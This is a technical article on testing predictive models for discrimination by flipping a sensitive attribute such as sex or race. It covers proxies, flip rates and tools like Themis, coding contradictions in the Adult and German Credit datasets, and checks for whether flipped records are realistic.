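# Testing a model by changing a person's sensitive attribute, and why the changed records are often unrealistic

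## What the test is for: sensitive attributes, proxies and three different questions

A common way to test a predictive model for discrimination is the attribute flip. The tester changes one characteristic in a person's record, usually sex or race, leaves every other entry alone, and runs the model again. A different prediction suggests that the model discriminates. But the test can wrongly flag a model or wrongly clear it, because sex and race tend to go together with other entries in the record. For example, if a census record lists someone as a husband, changing only the sex to female makes the record contradict itself. Other flipped records contain no contradiction but describe a kind of person who is very rare.

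A predictive model here is a function f that takes the features recorded about a person, X, and returns a prediction, Ŷ = f(X). For a loan, X might hold income, savings and years in work, and Ŷ is a prediction of whether the applicant will repay. A cut-off turns that prediction into an approval or a rejection. A learning algorithm has usually chosen f by fitting it to past cases, but a tester doesn't need to know how it did so. The tester only needs to be able to enter a record and see the prediction.

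A sensitive attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not improperly depend. Which characteristics count is a legal and political matter, and the lists differ. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including disability, pregnancy and marriage. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, also covers people whose income comes from public assistance. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, sensibly distinguish the legal category from the data column that represents it, since the column may be missing or guessed. Sharma (2026), writing from inside a lending company in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that lenders rarely observe race and often estimate it from surname and address.

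### Proxies, and two kinds of discrimination

A proxy is another feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute. Postcode is the standard example for race. Sharma adds surnames, occupations and the length of a person's credit history, which can stand in for age. Credit history is an awkward case because it is reasonable for a lender to consider its length.

Some proxies work alone and others only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that the name on a résumé can reveal the applicant's sex by itself, while browsing history reveals it through many small clues. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows how such clues add up. When it was written, American visitors to Pinterest were slightly more likely than others to be women. Nobody could guess a person's sex from that fact alone with any confidence, but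 enough similarly weak facts together make the guess accurate. A model can therefore still sort people by A even if A is not among its inputs.

The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, as the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* describe it, means applying the same policy to everyone when it particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic and whoever applies it cannot justify it.

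American law has rough counterparts in disparate treatment and disparate impact, but whether disparate impact applies to credit is disputed. Under a CFPB rule published in April 2026, to take effect 90 days later, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. A neutral criterion is a problem under the rule only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or hurt people on a protected basis. Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October to undo the change.

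Grazioso and colleagues hold that algorithms typically discriminate through proxies, so the doctrine of indirect discrimination usually applies to them. Flipping a sensitive attribute tests for direct discrimination instead, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with the test.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender looks at one feature, X, the number of years an applicant has been continuously employed. Applicants come from two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1. In both groups, X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 10 in group 0 and 6 in group 1. Real groups rarely differ this much on a single feature, but the exaggerated gap makes the problem easier to see.

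The lender has two models to choose from. Model 1 does not use A and approves anyone with at least eight years. Model 2 approves anyone whose X + 4A is at least 11, so an applicant in group 0 needs eleven years and one in group 1 needs seven. Our example applicant is in group 1 and has seven years.

| | Approves if | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Applicant with A = 1, X = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
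| Model 1 | X ≥ 8 | 97.7% | 2.3% | rejected |
| Model 2 | X + 4A ≥ 11 | 15.9% | 15.9% | approved |

The rates follow from where each bar lies in each group's normal distribution. Eight years is two standard deviations below the mean of group 0 and two above the mean of group 1, so 97.7% of group 0 and 2.3% of group 1 are above it. Each of Model 2's bars is one standard deviation above its group's mean, so 15.9% of each group is above its bar.

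Years of employment is an extreme proxy here. The best way to guess an applicant's group from X alone is to say "group 0" for everyone with eight years or more, which is right 97.7% of the time. Eight years is also Model 1's cut-off, so Model 1 approves exactly the applicants this rule puts in group 0, even though it has no access to A.

Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, means that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Model 2 satisfies this condition, but Model 1 is far from satisfying it.

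Parity alone doesn't show that Model 2 is fair, because it describes groups and is compatible with odd treatment of the people in them. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) imagines loan software whose applicants are either green or purple. It approves the 30% of green applicants who have the most savings and a random 30% of the purple ones. The approval rates match, but the software uses a different procedure for each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a more malicious case, in which a firm deliberately does business with the wrong members of a minority, possibly to make the rest look bad.

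Parity is not enough in law either. Grazioso and colleagues note that in EU law parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination, although a gap in rates can be enough to shift the burden of proof onto the firm. An American lender could not use Model 2 at all if A were race or sex, because the CFPB's commentary lets a credit-scoring system use age, under conditions, but no other prohibited characteristic.

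### One sentence, three questions

When people ask about a man's application, "Would the model have decided differently for a woman?", they may want to know any of three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

**Does the output depend on the attribute as an input?** This question concerns only the function f. Galhotra and colleagues test their loan software by feeding in two applications with the same name, income, savings, employment status and loan amount but a different race, and checking whether the answers agree. They define the software as fair only if the answers agree for every such pair, and they measure unfairness as the fraction of inputs for which the answers disagree.

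They call a disagreement "causal discrimination", but the word "causal" can mislead. It means that changing the input changes the output, which a tester can establish by experiment, running the software once with each input. The test does not measure whether being purple has affected a person's savings.

We can answer this for the invented lender by reading its rules. Model 1 does not include A, but Model 2 does, and it makes a difference for the applicant, whose total is 11 with A = 1 and 7 with A = 0.

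**Does the model treat a similar person from the other group the same?** Now there are two people, and someone has to say what makes them similar. Dwork and colleagues build a whole definition of fairness on this. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, small when the two are alike for the purpose at hand. The model assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and the requirement is

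D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. In words, the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people do. With one common choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval probabilities at most ten percentage points apart. (A hard cut-off like the lender's fails this for people just either side of the bar, if the distance between them is small. Dwork and colleagues let decisions be partly random, which allows approval to tail off gradually.)

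The result of the test depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues would like a regulator or civil rights organisation to set d publicly and keep it open to revision, and they concede that finding a defensible measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Most testing tools make a simpler choice. According to *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), they compare a woman who complains about a hiring decision with a man who has the same work experience, or a non-white loan applicant with a white one who has the same credit score.

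In the lender example, the usual choice is to compare the applicant with a member of group 0 who also has seven years of employment. Model 1 rejects both people, while Model 2 approves the applicant and rejects the other. But two people can count as similar without having the same entries in their records. Dwork and colleagues mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, in effect treating a lower score from one student as equal to a higher score from another. A lender might likewise match seven years of employment in group 1 with eleven in group 0. Under that comparison, Model 2 treats the pair alike and Model 1 treats them differently.

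**Would this person have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group, with all that would have followed?** Someone who had belonged to the other group all along might have gone to a different school, worked in a different trade or taken fewer breaks from work, and their record would then differ in more than A. Kusner and colleagues ask the question in this form. They hold fixed only the things that A does not causally affect, and let the rest change as it would have. Working out those changes requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what causes what. They also stress that asking this question is different from comparing two separate people who happen to have the same X.

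For the applicant, the answer depends on why the groups differ. Suppose belonging to group 1 reduces people's employment by those four years, for example through hiring practices or unpaid care work. In group 0 the applicant would then have had eleven years, and both models would have approved the application. Model 2 therefore gives the same decision in either group, while Model 1 rejects the actual applicant but would have approved them in group 0. Now suppose group membership has no effect on employment, and the gap arises only because the lender advertises to older people in group 0. The applicant would still have had seven years in group 0, so Model 1 would reject them in either group, while Model 2's decision would change. The lender's records would look identical in both cases, so X and A alone can't show which explanation is correct.

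These questions are easy to confuse. *Counterfactual Fairness*, by Kusner and colleagues, proposes a criterion of the same name. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) summarises it as whether a decision would change if the sensitive attribute were different "while holding other factors constant". Read literally, that describes an attribute flip. If group membership explains the gap in employment, an attribute flip leaves the applicant with seven years and Model 1 passes, whereas Kusner and colleagues' criterion gives the applicant eleven years and Model 1 fails.

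## Running the basic test: change the attribute, keep the rest, compare predictions

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), an American appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of another race, sex or age if "everything else had been the same". *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects* (Shingaki and Kuroki, 2024) links this wording to the "twin test", another name for the attribute flip, in which twins who differ only in sex should get the same prediction. A tester can run the changed record through a model and see the prediction, whereas a court has to guess what the employer would have done.

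### From base records to a flip rate

The tester starts with a set of base records. These may be real, such as last year's loan applications, or a program can generate them from a schema, which is a list of the fields and the values each field can take. Real records show how the model behaves for the people whose cases it decides. Generated records cover more of the inputs the model could receive, but their values need checking. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, warn that their generator may produce a person aged 150, and they cut such values back to the allowed range.

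For each base record, the tester changes A, leaves every other field alone and runs the model on both versions. If A has more than two values, as race usually does, the tester can try one alternative or all of them. Trying all of them gives the prediction more chances to change, so two flip rates are comparable only if the testers made the same choice. Some models give different answers when run twice on the same record. The tester should first measure how often this happens by running the unchanged base records twice.

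Dahal and Kacker (2026) report in *TabChange* that existing fairness tests simply flip the attribute, and they consider this adequate only when the attribute is weakly related to the other features. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) flip the attribute and also edit fields that would contradict the new value. For example, they change "husband" to "wife" when they change a man's record to female. They then label each pair of records by whether the two predictions agree.

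A single flip shows only whether the prediction for that record depends on A as an input. If the two predictions differ, it does, because nothing else differs between the two versions. If they agree, changing A made no difference for that record, though it may for others.

The flip rate is the share of tested records whose prediction changes:

flip rate = (number of records with f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′)) / (number of records tested),

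where x stands for the other features, a for the person's actual attribute and a′ for the changed one. For a model that outputs a number, such as a predicted salary, the tester has to decide how large a difference counts. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, let the user set that threshold.

The tester should also record the direction of each change, because the flip rate doesn't show it. Suppose 100 decisions out of 1,000 change, a flip rate of 10%. If the male version of the record gets the better result in all 100 cases, the model consistently gives men an advantage. If each version does better in 50 cases, the model may be combining sex with some other feature, for instance by adding points for married men and for single women.

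A flip rate from a sample is an estimate. If the tester picked r records at random and the prediction changed for a share p of them, the margin of error is about

z·√(p(1 − p)/r),

where z depends on how confident the tester wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence, 2.58 for 99%). With 1,000 records and a flip rate of 8%, the 95% margin is 1.7 percentage points either way. The formula breaks down if no predictions change, because p = 0 makes the margin zero however few records the tester tried. A common rule of thumb for that case puts the upper limit at 3/r, again with 95% confidence. So 300 records without a single change are still compatible with a true flip rate of 1%.

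### Why changes cluster near the cut-off

Most models first compute a score s(x, a), where a is the sensitive attribute and x is the rest of the record, and then compare it with a cut-off t to make a decision. Changing a to a′ moves the score, but the decision changes only if the score crosses t, which requires it to move farther than its original distance from t.

Suppose a lender's model scores people from 0 to 100 and gives men three points more than otherwise identical women, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60. Changing women's records to male then alters the decision only for women who scored at least 57 but less than 60. If 12% of women are in that band, the flip rate for women is 12%. If the lender raises the cut-off to 90, and only 1% of women score between 87 and 90, the flip rate drops to 1%, even though the model still gives men three extra points.

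A low flip rate is weak evidence that the attribute hardly matters. The rate may be low because few people score near the cut-off, and a change in lending policy could move the cut-off to where many do. A tester who can see the scores should report the average change in score alongside the flip rate.

### Themis

Galhotra and colleagues automated the test in a tool called Themis. Their "causal discrimination score" is a flip rate over every input the schema allows. A record counts as a flip if changing the attribute to at least one other value changes the output. The tester can also vary several attributes together.

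Trying every input is rarely feasible, so Themis estimates the score by sampling. It draws a record uniformly at random from the schema and runs the software on it. It then runs the software on the records that differ from the first only in the chosen attributes, and adds one to a count as soon as one gets a different output. The estimate, p, is the count divided by r, the number of records drawn so far. After a minimum number of draws, Themis starts computing the margin of error, z·√(p(1 − p)/r), and it stops once the margin falls below a limit the user has set.

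In one experiment, Galhotra and colleagues asked for 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. If p is 0.10, the loop can stop after 239 records, since 2.576 × √(0.10 × 0.90/239) is just under 0.05. The worst case, p = 0.50, takes 664 records. But a margin of five percentage points is wide if the score is only 10%, and narrowing it to one point would take about 6,000 records.

The user can also supply the records, such as a sample of a bank's customers. Themis then gives no confidence level, because the result's reliability depends on how well the sample represents the people the software will judge. Galhotra and colleagues mostly prefer the full range of inputs, arguing that using only realistic records can hide discrimination.

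Researchers ran Themis on 20 versions of eight systems. Some use American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the others use German bank data to predict whether a person is a good credit risk. Twelve of the 20 were designed to avoid discriminating by race or sex. One of the 12, a decision tree meant to be fair between the sexes, still gave a different prediction for 11.27% of inputs when Themis changed the sex, and for 38.40% when it changed the race. In most cases, the systems with no fairness measures changed their predictions for a smaller share of inputs than the ones designed to be fair.

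The same decision tree shows why direction matters. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Themis draws the other features in the same way for both sexes, so this gap is the difference between the share of inputs for which only the male version gets a favourable prediction and the share for which only the female version does. The two shares add up to 11.27%, so one must be about 5.9% and the other about 5.4%, and they nearly cancel when group rates are compared.

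These figures contain sampling error. By the same arithmetic, the gap between the groups can't be larger than the flip rate, yet one system has a gap of 8.90 points between the sexes and a flip rate of 7.20%. A difference of a point or two between systems therefore means little.

In the most striking result, changing race and country together could alter one standard system's prediction for 98.1% of inputs, although changing race alone did so for only 0.05%. The census data have about 40 countries and five race categories, so each record has around 200 versions, and a record counts toward the 98.1% if any one of them gets a different prediction. Any one particular new combination might be much less likely to change a person's prediction.

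Adding an attribute to the set never lowers the score. If the score for race alone exceeds the user's limit, every larger set that includes race must exceed it too, so Themis skips those sets. In the experiment with a 0.05 margin, this cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average.

### Searching for failures

Random drawing is slow if only a few inputs fail, and there may be a great many inputs. The data sets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records. Du and Chen describe the goal of fairness testing as finding as many distinct failing records as possible. Most tools with this goal search in two stages. Aequitas, built by Udeshi and colleagues, first draws records at random until it has found some that fail the flip. It then changes the other features of those records in small steps. Similar inputs usually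 get similar outputs, so a failing record probably has failing neighbours. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) use the gradient of a neural network, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. Their tool follows the gradient to push both versions of a record towards the cut-off until they land on opposite sides. In their worked example, flipping the sex in a census record does not change the prediction at first. After the tool alters five other fields, including weekly working hours from 40 to 41, the flip does change it. The tool then moves the hours back to 40, keeps the other alterations, and counts the result as another failing record.

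The number of records found whose prediction changes with the sensitive attribute mostly reflects how well the search worked. Udeshi and colleagues tested one classifier that was designed to be fair. Its prediction changed for 3.45% of randomly drawn inputs and for 70.32% of inputs from the most directed search. They estimated from repeated uniform sampling that the prediction would change for 3.86% of the whole input space, so treating 70.32% as the flip rate would overstate the problem by a factor of 18.

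Even the 3.86% is a share of possible inputs, and real applicants may be concentrated in quite different parts of the input space. *Latent Imitator* (2023) points out that records from earlier generators are not guaranteed to resemble natural ones. Zheng and colleagues report that NeuronFair generates about 5.84 times as many failing records as earlier tools, but this figure compares tools and doesn't measure how unfair the tested models are. According to *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025), work of this kind typically reports that failing cases exist without testing whether disparities between groups are statistically significant.

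The searches are more useful for debugging. One failing record proves that the model depends on the attribute somewhere, and many can help repair the model. Udeshi and colleagues added some of the failing records to the training data and retrained the classifier, which lowered their estimate from 3.86% to 2.89%.

### Removing the attribute

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, ran this test on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants and label each one's credit as good or bad. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They then changed the sex of the married and divorced applicants in the test data, which was complicated because one field holds both sex and marital status. The predicted class changed for 8.8% of these applicants. When changing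 an attribute changes the predictions, the obvious remedy is to delete it from the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness.

The weights on that field differed by at most 0.24 between the female category and any male category, and in a logistic regression a difference of that size can move a probability by at most 6 percentage points. So the applicants whose class changed must already have been near the cut-off.

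Verma and Rubin then refitted the model without any feature derived from sex and repeated the test, and no predictions changed. They took this as a sign that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex, since otherwise the second result would have looked like the first.

This inference fails because the second model computes its prediction, g(x), from the other features alone. Flipping the applicant's sex leaves x unchanged, so the model must give the same prediction for both records. The test would have found no changes even if x had included the applicant's first name or an exact copy of the sex column under another heading, because the flip would have left both alone. Verma and Rubin's result of zero is therefore compatible with an assumption they make later in the same article, for the sake of an example, that length of employment reveals an applicant's sex.

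The basic test can find no changed decisions even when ethnicity affects them indirectly. Akash and colleagues tested a small hiring program that uses only the rank of an applicant's college and years of experience, so changing ethnicity alone can't change any decision. In the simulated population, however, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower. When Akash and colleagues changed ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, 2,250 of 30,000 applicants got a different decision. They could make this adjustment because the simulation specifies exactly how ethnicity affects college rank, which real data do not.

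To look for proxies, one can try to predict the attribute from the remaining features. If the prediction works, the information is available to the model, although the model may not be using it. A flip rate of zero is still useful as a check that the programmers removed the attribute and that no later step in the software puts it back.

### The lender's two models

Model 1, the invented lender's eight-year rule, does not use the applicant's group, so its flip rate is 0 for any set of records, even though it approves nearly all of group 0 and hardly anyone in group 1.

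Model 2's threshold is eleven years for group 0 and seven for group 1. Changing a person's group changes which threshold applies, so the decision changes for everyone with at least seven years but fewer than eleven.

| Base records | Flip rate, Model 1 | Flip rate, Model 2 | Change under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0% | 84.0% | rejected, then approved |
| Group 1 | 0% | 15.9% | approved, then rejected |
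| Both groups in equal numbers | 0% | about 50% | both of these |
| Generated: either group, X uniform from 0 to 20 years | 0% | 20% | both of these |

The range from seven to eleven years contains 84.0% of group 0, whose mean is ten years, because it runs from three standard deviations below that mean to one above it. It contains only 15.9% of group 1, whose mean is six years, because it starts one standard deviation above that mean. The generated records are spread evenly over 20 years, so this four-year range contains about a fifth of them.

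The version of a record with A = 1 always does at least as well as the version with A = 0, and changing A from 0 to 1 always adds four points to the total X + 4A. Only the flip rate varies, from 15.9% to 84.0%, because it depends on how many of the base records fall between the two bars. A flip rate for Model 2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also says whose records were used.

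## Checking whether the changed record could exist

A flipped record is impossible if it contradicts itself, either by definition or because of how the data set codes its entries. It is implausible if it contains no contradiction but its combination of values is very rare in the population. A tester can often find impossible records by reading the documentation, but needs data on real people to find implausible ones.

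### Contradictions in the coding

Much fairness research uses the Adult data, a set of American census records. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page lists 48,842 records from the 1994 census database. Sex is one column. Another gives the person's relationship to others in the household, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists "Husband" and "Wife" as separate values for it. The main file, which holds 32,561 of the records, has these counts:

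| Relationship | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,192 | 1 |
| Wife | 2 | 1,566 |
| Unmarried | 792 | 2,654 |
| Not in family | 4,430 | 3,875 |
| Own child | 2,823 | 2,245 |
| Other relative | 551 | 430 |
| Total | 21,790 | 10,771 |

Husbands make up 61% of the men and wives 15% of the women, so flipping the sex in every record would make about 45% of the records contradictory. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) presents a debugging tool that plots such counts. In its histogram for women, the "husband" category looks empty.

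The one female husband and two male wives are probably recording errors, since no American state allowed same-sex marriage in 1994. *Pink Work* (2018), a study of same-sex marriage and employment, describes the same problem in other American census data. Opposite-sex married couples are so numerous that even a low rate of mistakes in recording sex creates many apparent same-sex couples.

Whether a flipped record is impossible can also depend on the questionnaire. According to *Commuting to work and gender-conforming social norms* (2022), the American Community Survey, a large census survey, began offering "opposite-sex husband/wife/spouse" and "same-sex husband/wife/spouse" as separate answers in 2019. Men and women can give either answer, so changing the sex in one of these records leaves that record consistent. But if the file covers the whole household, the changed record would contradict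 the spouse's record.

The German Credit data have a more serious problem. One column holds both sex and marital status, so changing the sex requires choosing a new code for the two together. The documentation Verma and Rubin used included a code for single women, but none of the 1,000 applicants had it. Changing a single man to a single woman would have given the model a value absent from its training data, so they tested only married and divorced applicants.

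The documentation was wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version that draws on work by Ulrike Grömping. In it, single men share a code with women who are not single, so the sex of anyone with that code is unknown. The table compares the old and corrected meanings of each code, using the shares in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets used in fairness research.

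| Share of applicants | Old reading | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | single man | married or widowed man |
| 31.0% | married or divorced woman | single man, or woman who is not single |
| 9.2% | married man | single woman |
| 5.0% | divorced man | divorced or separated man |

So the data do include single women, but the old documentation labeled them as married men. A tester who relied on it to turn a "married woman" into a "married man" would have replaced the shared code with the code for single women. The flip that changed 8.8% of Verma and Rubin's predictions therefore shows that the model responds to this column, but not how it responds to sex. Even the corrected codes include no category for widows, so it is unclear which code a widower should get after a flip.

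### Implausible records and overlap

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) note that, because of residential segregation, changing someone's race but not their zip code can produce a person who "may not exist statistically". No coding rule excludes this combination, and a few such people may live in the area, but a model trained on real applicants will have had little or no data on them.

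Overlap makes this idea precise. Let x be the features other than A, and a′ the group to which the flip assigns the person. Among people with features x, the share who belong to that group is P(A = a′ | x). Overlap holds at x if

P(A = a′ | x) ≥ ε,

where ε is a minimum that the tester chooses. For an impossible record the share is zero, apart from recording errors. For an implausible one it is positive but small.

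The invented lender's applicant has seven years of employment, one more than the average in group 1 and three fewer than the average in group 0. At seven years, the height of the bell curve is 0.0044 for group 0 and 0.2420 for group 1. The groups are equally large, so Bayes' rule gives

P(A = 0 | X = 7) = 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.2420) ≈ 1.8%.

Fewer than one in fifty people with the applicant's employment history are in group 0. The flipped record would also be unusual within group 0, where only 0.13% of people have an employment history of seven years or less.

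The 1.8% depends on the sizes of the groups, but the 0.13% does not. If group 0 were nine times as large as group 1, about 14% of people with seven years would belong to it, and overlap would look much better, but seven years would be just as unusual for a member of group 0 as before. Conversely, if a group makes up 2% of the population and its members otherwise resemble everyone else, P(A = a′ | x) is 2% for every x, even though the flipped records are ordinary for members of the group. It therefore helps to compare P(A = a′ | x) with the group's share of the population.

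### How weak correlations add up

Few real features separate two groups as sharply as the lender's years of employment do, but many weak proxies together can.

Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the two means are δ apart. Take a person who is z standard deviations from their own group's mean, counting z as positive if they lie on the side away from the other group. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the value fits the person's own group, a, than the other group, a′:

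log [p(x | a) / p(x | a′)] = δ²/2 + δz.

Since z averages zero within the person's group, the expected value is δ²/2. For a gap of half a standard deviation, this is 0.125, which corresponds to odds of about 1.13 to 1. Guessing a person's group from this one feature would be right only about 60% of the time.

Log-likelihood ratios add up when features are independent within each group. With 40 such features, the expected total is 40 × 0.125 = 5. Since e⁵ ≈ 148, the odds for a typical person are about 148 to 1 in favour of their original group. If the groups are equally large, P(A = a′ | x) is about 0.7%, so the overlap is worse than for the lender's applicant. Guessing a person's group from all 40 features would succeed about 94% of the time. Forty is not an extreme number of features. Verma and Rubin's model had 48 after they turned each category into a yes-or-no column.

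People vary widely around this typical figure, because the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Roughly 6% of people fit the other group better than their own, while about 16% have odds above 3,500 to 1 in favour of their own. Changing the attribute can therefore produce reasonable records for some people and very strange ones for others.

Real features also give overlapping information. If all 40 were copies of one feature, the total would stay at 0.125. Most data sets fall between the two cases, although some features reveal more in combination than separately. You can't tell which case applies by looking at one column at a time. In the example, every column shows only a modest difference between the groups.

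### Checks, from the simplest to the most demanding

The tester first checks the documentation for coding rules that connect the sensitive attribute with other columns, then adds constraints from general knowledge. *Building a large synthetic population from Australian census data* (2020) describes a program that creates artificial people and excludes any married person aged 14 or under. *Latent Imitator* gives the example of a test record in which a 10-year-old receives a loan.

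These rules are easy to apply, but they don't catch combinations that are merely rare. They can also exclude real people. For simplicity, the Australian program assumes that every married person has a spouse of the opposite sex, even though the census data include same-sex couples. People can also disagree about the rules. When Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change the sex in a census record and then edit other fields, some thought that a separated person could still count as a husband or wife. The documentation can also be wrong, as German Credit shows.

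**Cross-tabulations.** Next the tester counts how often each value of A occurs with each value of every other column, as in the table of husbands and wives. The counts can expose a contradiction that the documentation doesn't mention. The tester first has to group numerical features such as income into bands, and wide bands can hide a range of values that never occurs with a given value of A.

An empty cell may mean that a combination is impossible, or that the sample happened to miss it. If none of the 300 people in some occupation are women, the true share could still be around 1%, by the 3/r rule of thumb (here 3/300). A cell with one or two people may contain only errors. A larger limitation is that a table of the sensitive attribute against one other column misses combinations of several columns. The Adult dataset has 13 columns besides sex, so checking sex against each one takes 13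 tables. Checking it against every pair takes 78 tables, and against every set of three takes 286, with fewer people in each cell.

A classifier that predicts A from the other features helps to find implausible records as well as proxies. If it outputs a probability, that probability estimates P(A = a′ | x), which statisticians call a propensity score. This check can detect the combined effect of many weak proxies. The tester should train the classifier on different people from those it scores, and confirm that its probabilities are accurate. For example, among people given a 2% chance of being in group a′, about 2% should be in it. Accuracy matters most near zero, but it is hardest to confirm there because there are few people to count.

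The classifier's overall accuracy isn't enough, because one column may account for most of it. In Adult, the values "Husband" and "Wife" nearly determine sex for 45% of people, while the other 55% may be much harder to classify. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) keeps marital status in a credit card dataset but removes it from Adult, where its values trivially predict sex. Removing it can make sense for studying how well sex can be inferred. But if the model under test uses marital status, a plausibility check that leaves it out will make the flipped records look more realistic than they are.

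A classifier also compares the two groups only with each other. It might give a generated record of a 150-year-old a probability of 50% for each sex, because that age doesn't indicate either one, even though nobody is that old.

**Distance to the nearest real record.** The tester can check whether a flipped record is realistic by measuring how far it is from the most similar real record in the new group. Popoola and Sheppard use the same kind of search to replace the flipped record with a real person. They rescale the features so that differences in units don't matter, find the nearest person in the other group with the same recorded outcome, and can reject the match if the distance exceeds a limit. For a plausibility check, a sensible benchmark is the usual distance between real members of the new group and their own nearest neighbours.

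The result depends on which features count towards the distance. Popoola and Sheppard use financial features and exclude zip code because it is a proxy for race, so their distance can't show that a person's new race is rare in that person's neighbourhood. Even a distance that includes every column can miss a contradiction. A female "husband" may differ from a real wife in only one entry out of 14, so the distance between them is small. A recording error can also make the impossible record look realistic, because one miscoded woman in the file may match it almost exactly. Requiring several near neighbours instead of one reduces that risk.

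**Density estimates.** The last check estimates p(x | A = a′), or how common the features are within the new group. For the lender's applicant, group 0's density at seven years of employment is one ninetieth of its peak. The raw density is hard to interpret, since measuring employment in months instead of years would divide it by 12. A more useful measure is the share of real people in the group with an even lower density. For seven years in group 0, that share is 0.27%, counting people with either unusually long or unusually short employment.

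Density is difficult to estimate when there are many features. Dividing each of Adult's 13 other columns into only three bands would create about 1.6 million cells, but the dataset has only 48,842 people. Any estimate then relies heavily on assumptions about the empty cells. A low density can also mean that the person was unusual to begin with. Someone with a very rare occupation remains rare after a flip, so the tester should compare the record's density in the new group with its density in the original one.

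Some measures of realism apply to a whole batch of records and can completely miss unrealistic individual records. *Latent Imitator* lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as one way to compare generated data with real data. If the tester flips A in every record, the other columns don't change, so the statistic is zero for each of them, however absurd the individual records are. The flip does change the correlation between A and the other columns, which *Latent Imitator* also lists as a measure. In the lender's data, it changes the correlation between A and years of employment from about −0.89 to about +0.89.

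### Choosing a cut-off

Except for coding rules, these checks produce numbers with no natural cutoff between plausible and implausible records, so the tester has to choose one. The choice can change the result considerably. The table shows the results when the lender's tester changes people from group 1 to group 0 and keeps only records with P(A = 0 | x) at or above the cutoff. The flip rate is for Model 2, which requires eleven years of employment in group 0 but seven in group 1.

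| Minimum chance of being in group 0 | Years needed to meet it | Share of group 1 kept | Flip rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | 100% | 15.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.27 | 39% | 40% |
| 1% | 6.85 | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 7.26 | 10% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. The flip rate rises because a higher minimum removes people with short employment, whom Model 2 rejects in either group. With a minimum of 5%, everyone left has worked long enough to be approved in group 1, but almost nobody has in group 0. The example applicant, at 1.8%, passes a 1% minimum but not a 5% minimum.

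A stricter cut-off gives more realistic records but tests fewer people, and those people are unusual members of their own group. The amount of data also matters, because a 1% share means ten people if the file has 1,000 similar records but probably none if it has 30. The tester should choose the cut-off before looking at the predictions, so that the result can't influence the choice. They should also report the flip rate at several other cut-offs, along with the number of people each one excludes.

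## Judging a changed prediction when the record is unrealistic

A trained model returns a prediction for any record in the right format, even one for a female "husband". But training fits the model only to past cases. If none of them resembles the record, the prediction is an extrapolation. It depends on how that type of model handles unfamiliar records, and the data neither support nor contradict it.

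### Two models that agree on every real person

Suppose a lender's applicants resemble the people in the main Adult file, excluding the three whose sex and relationship contradict each other. Model 3 uses only savings and approves half of the husbands. Model 4 does the same but rejects anyone who is both female and a husband. No applicant fits that description, so the two models make the same decision about every applicant.

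Model 3 doesn't use sex, so its flip rate is zero. Under Model 4, the flip turns each of the 6,596 approved husbands into a female husband, whom the model rejects. These husbands are about 20% of all applicants, yet replacing Model 3 with Model 4 would not change any loan decisions.

Training can't choose between such models. A learning algorithm typically minimises the total error over the training records,

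Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, aᵢ)),

where L measures how far the prediction for person i is from the actual outcome yᵢ. Two models that agree on every training record have the same total.

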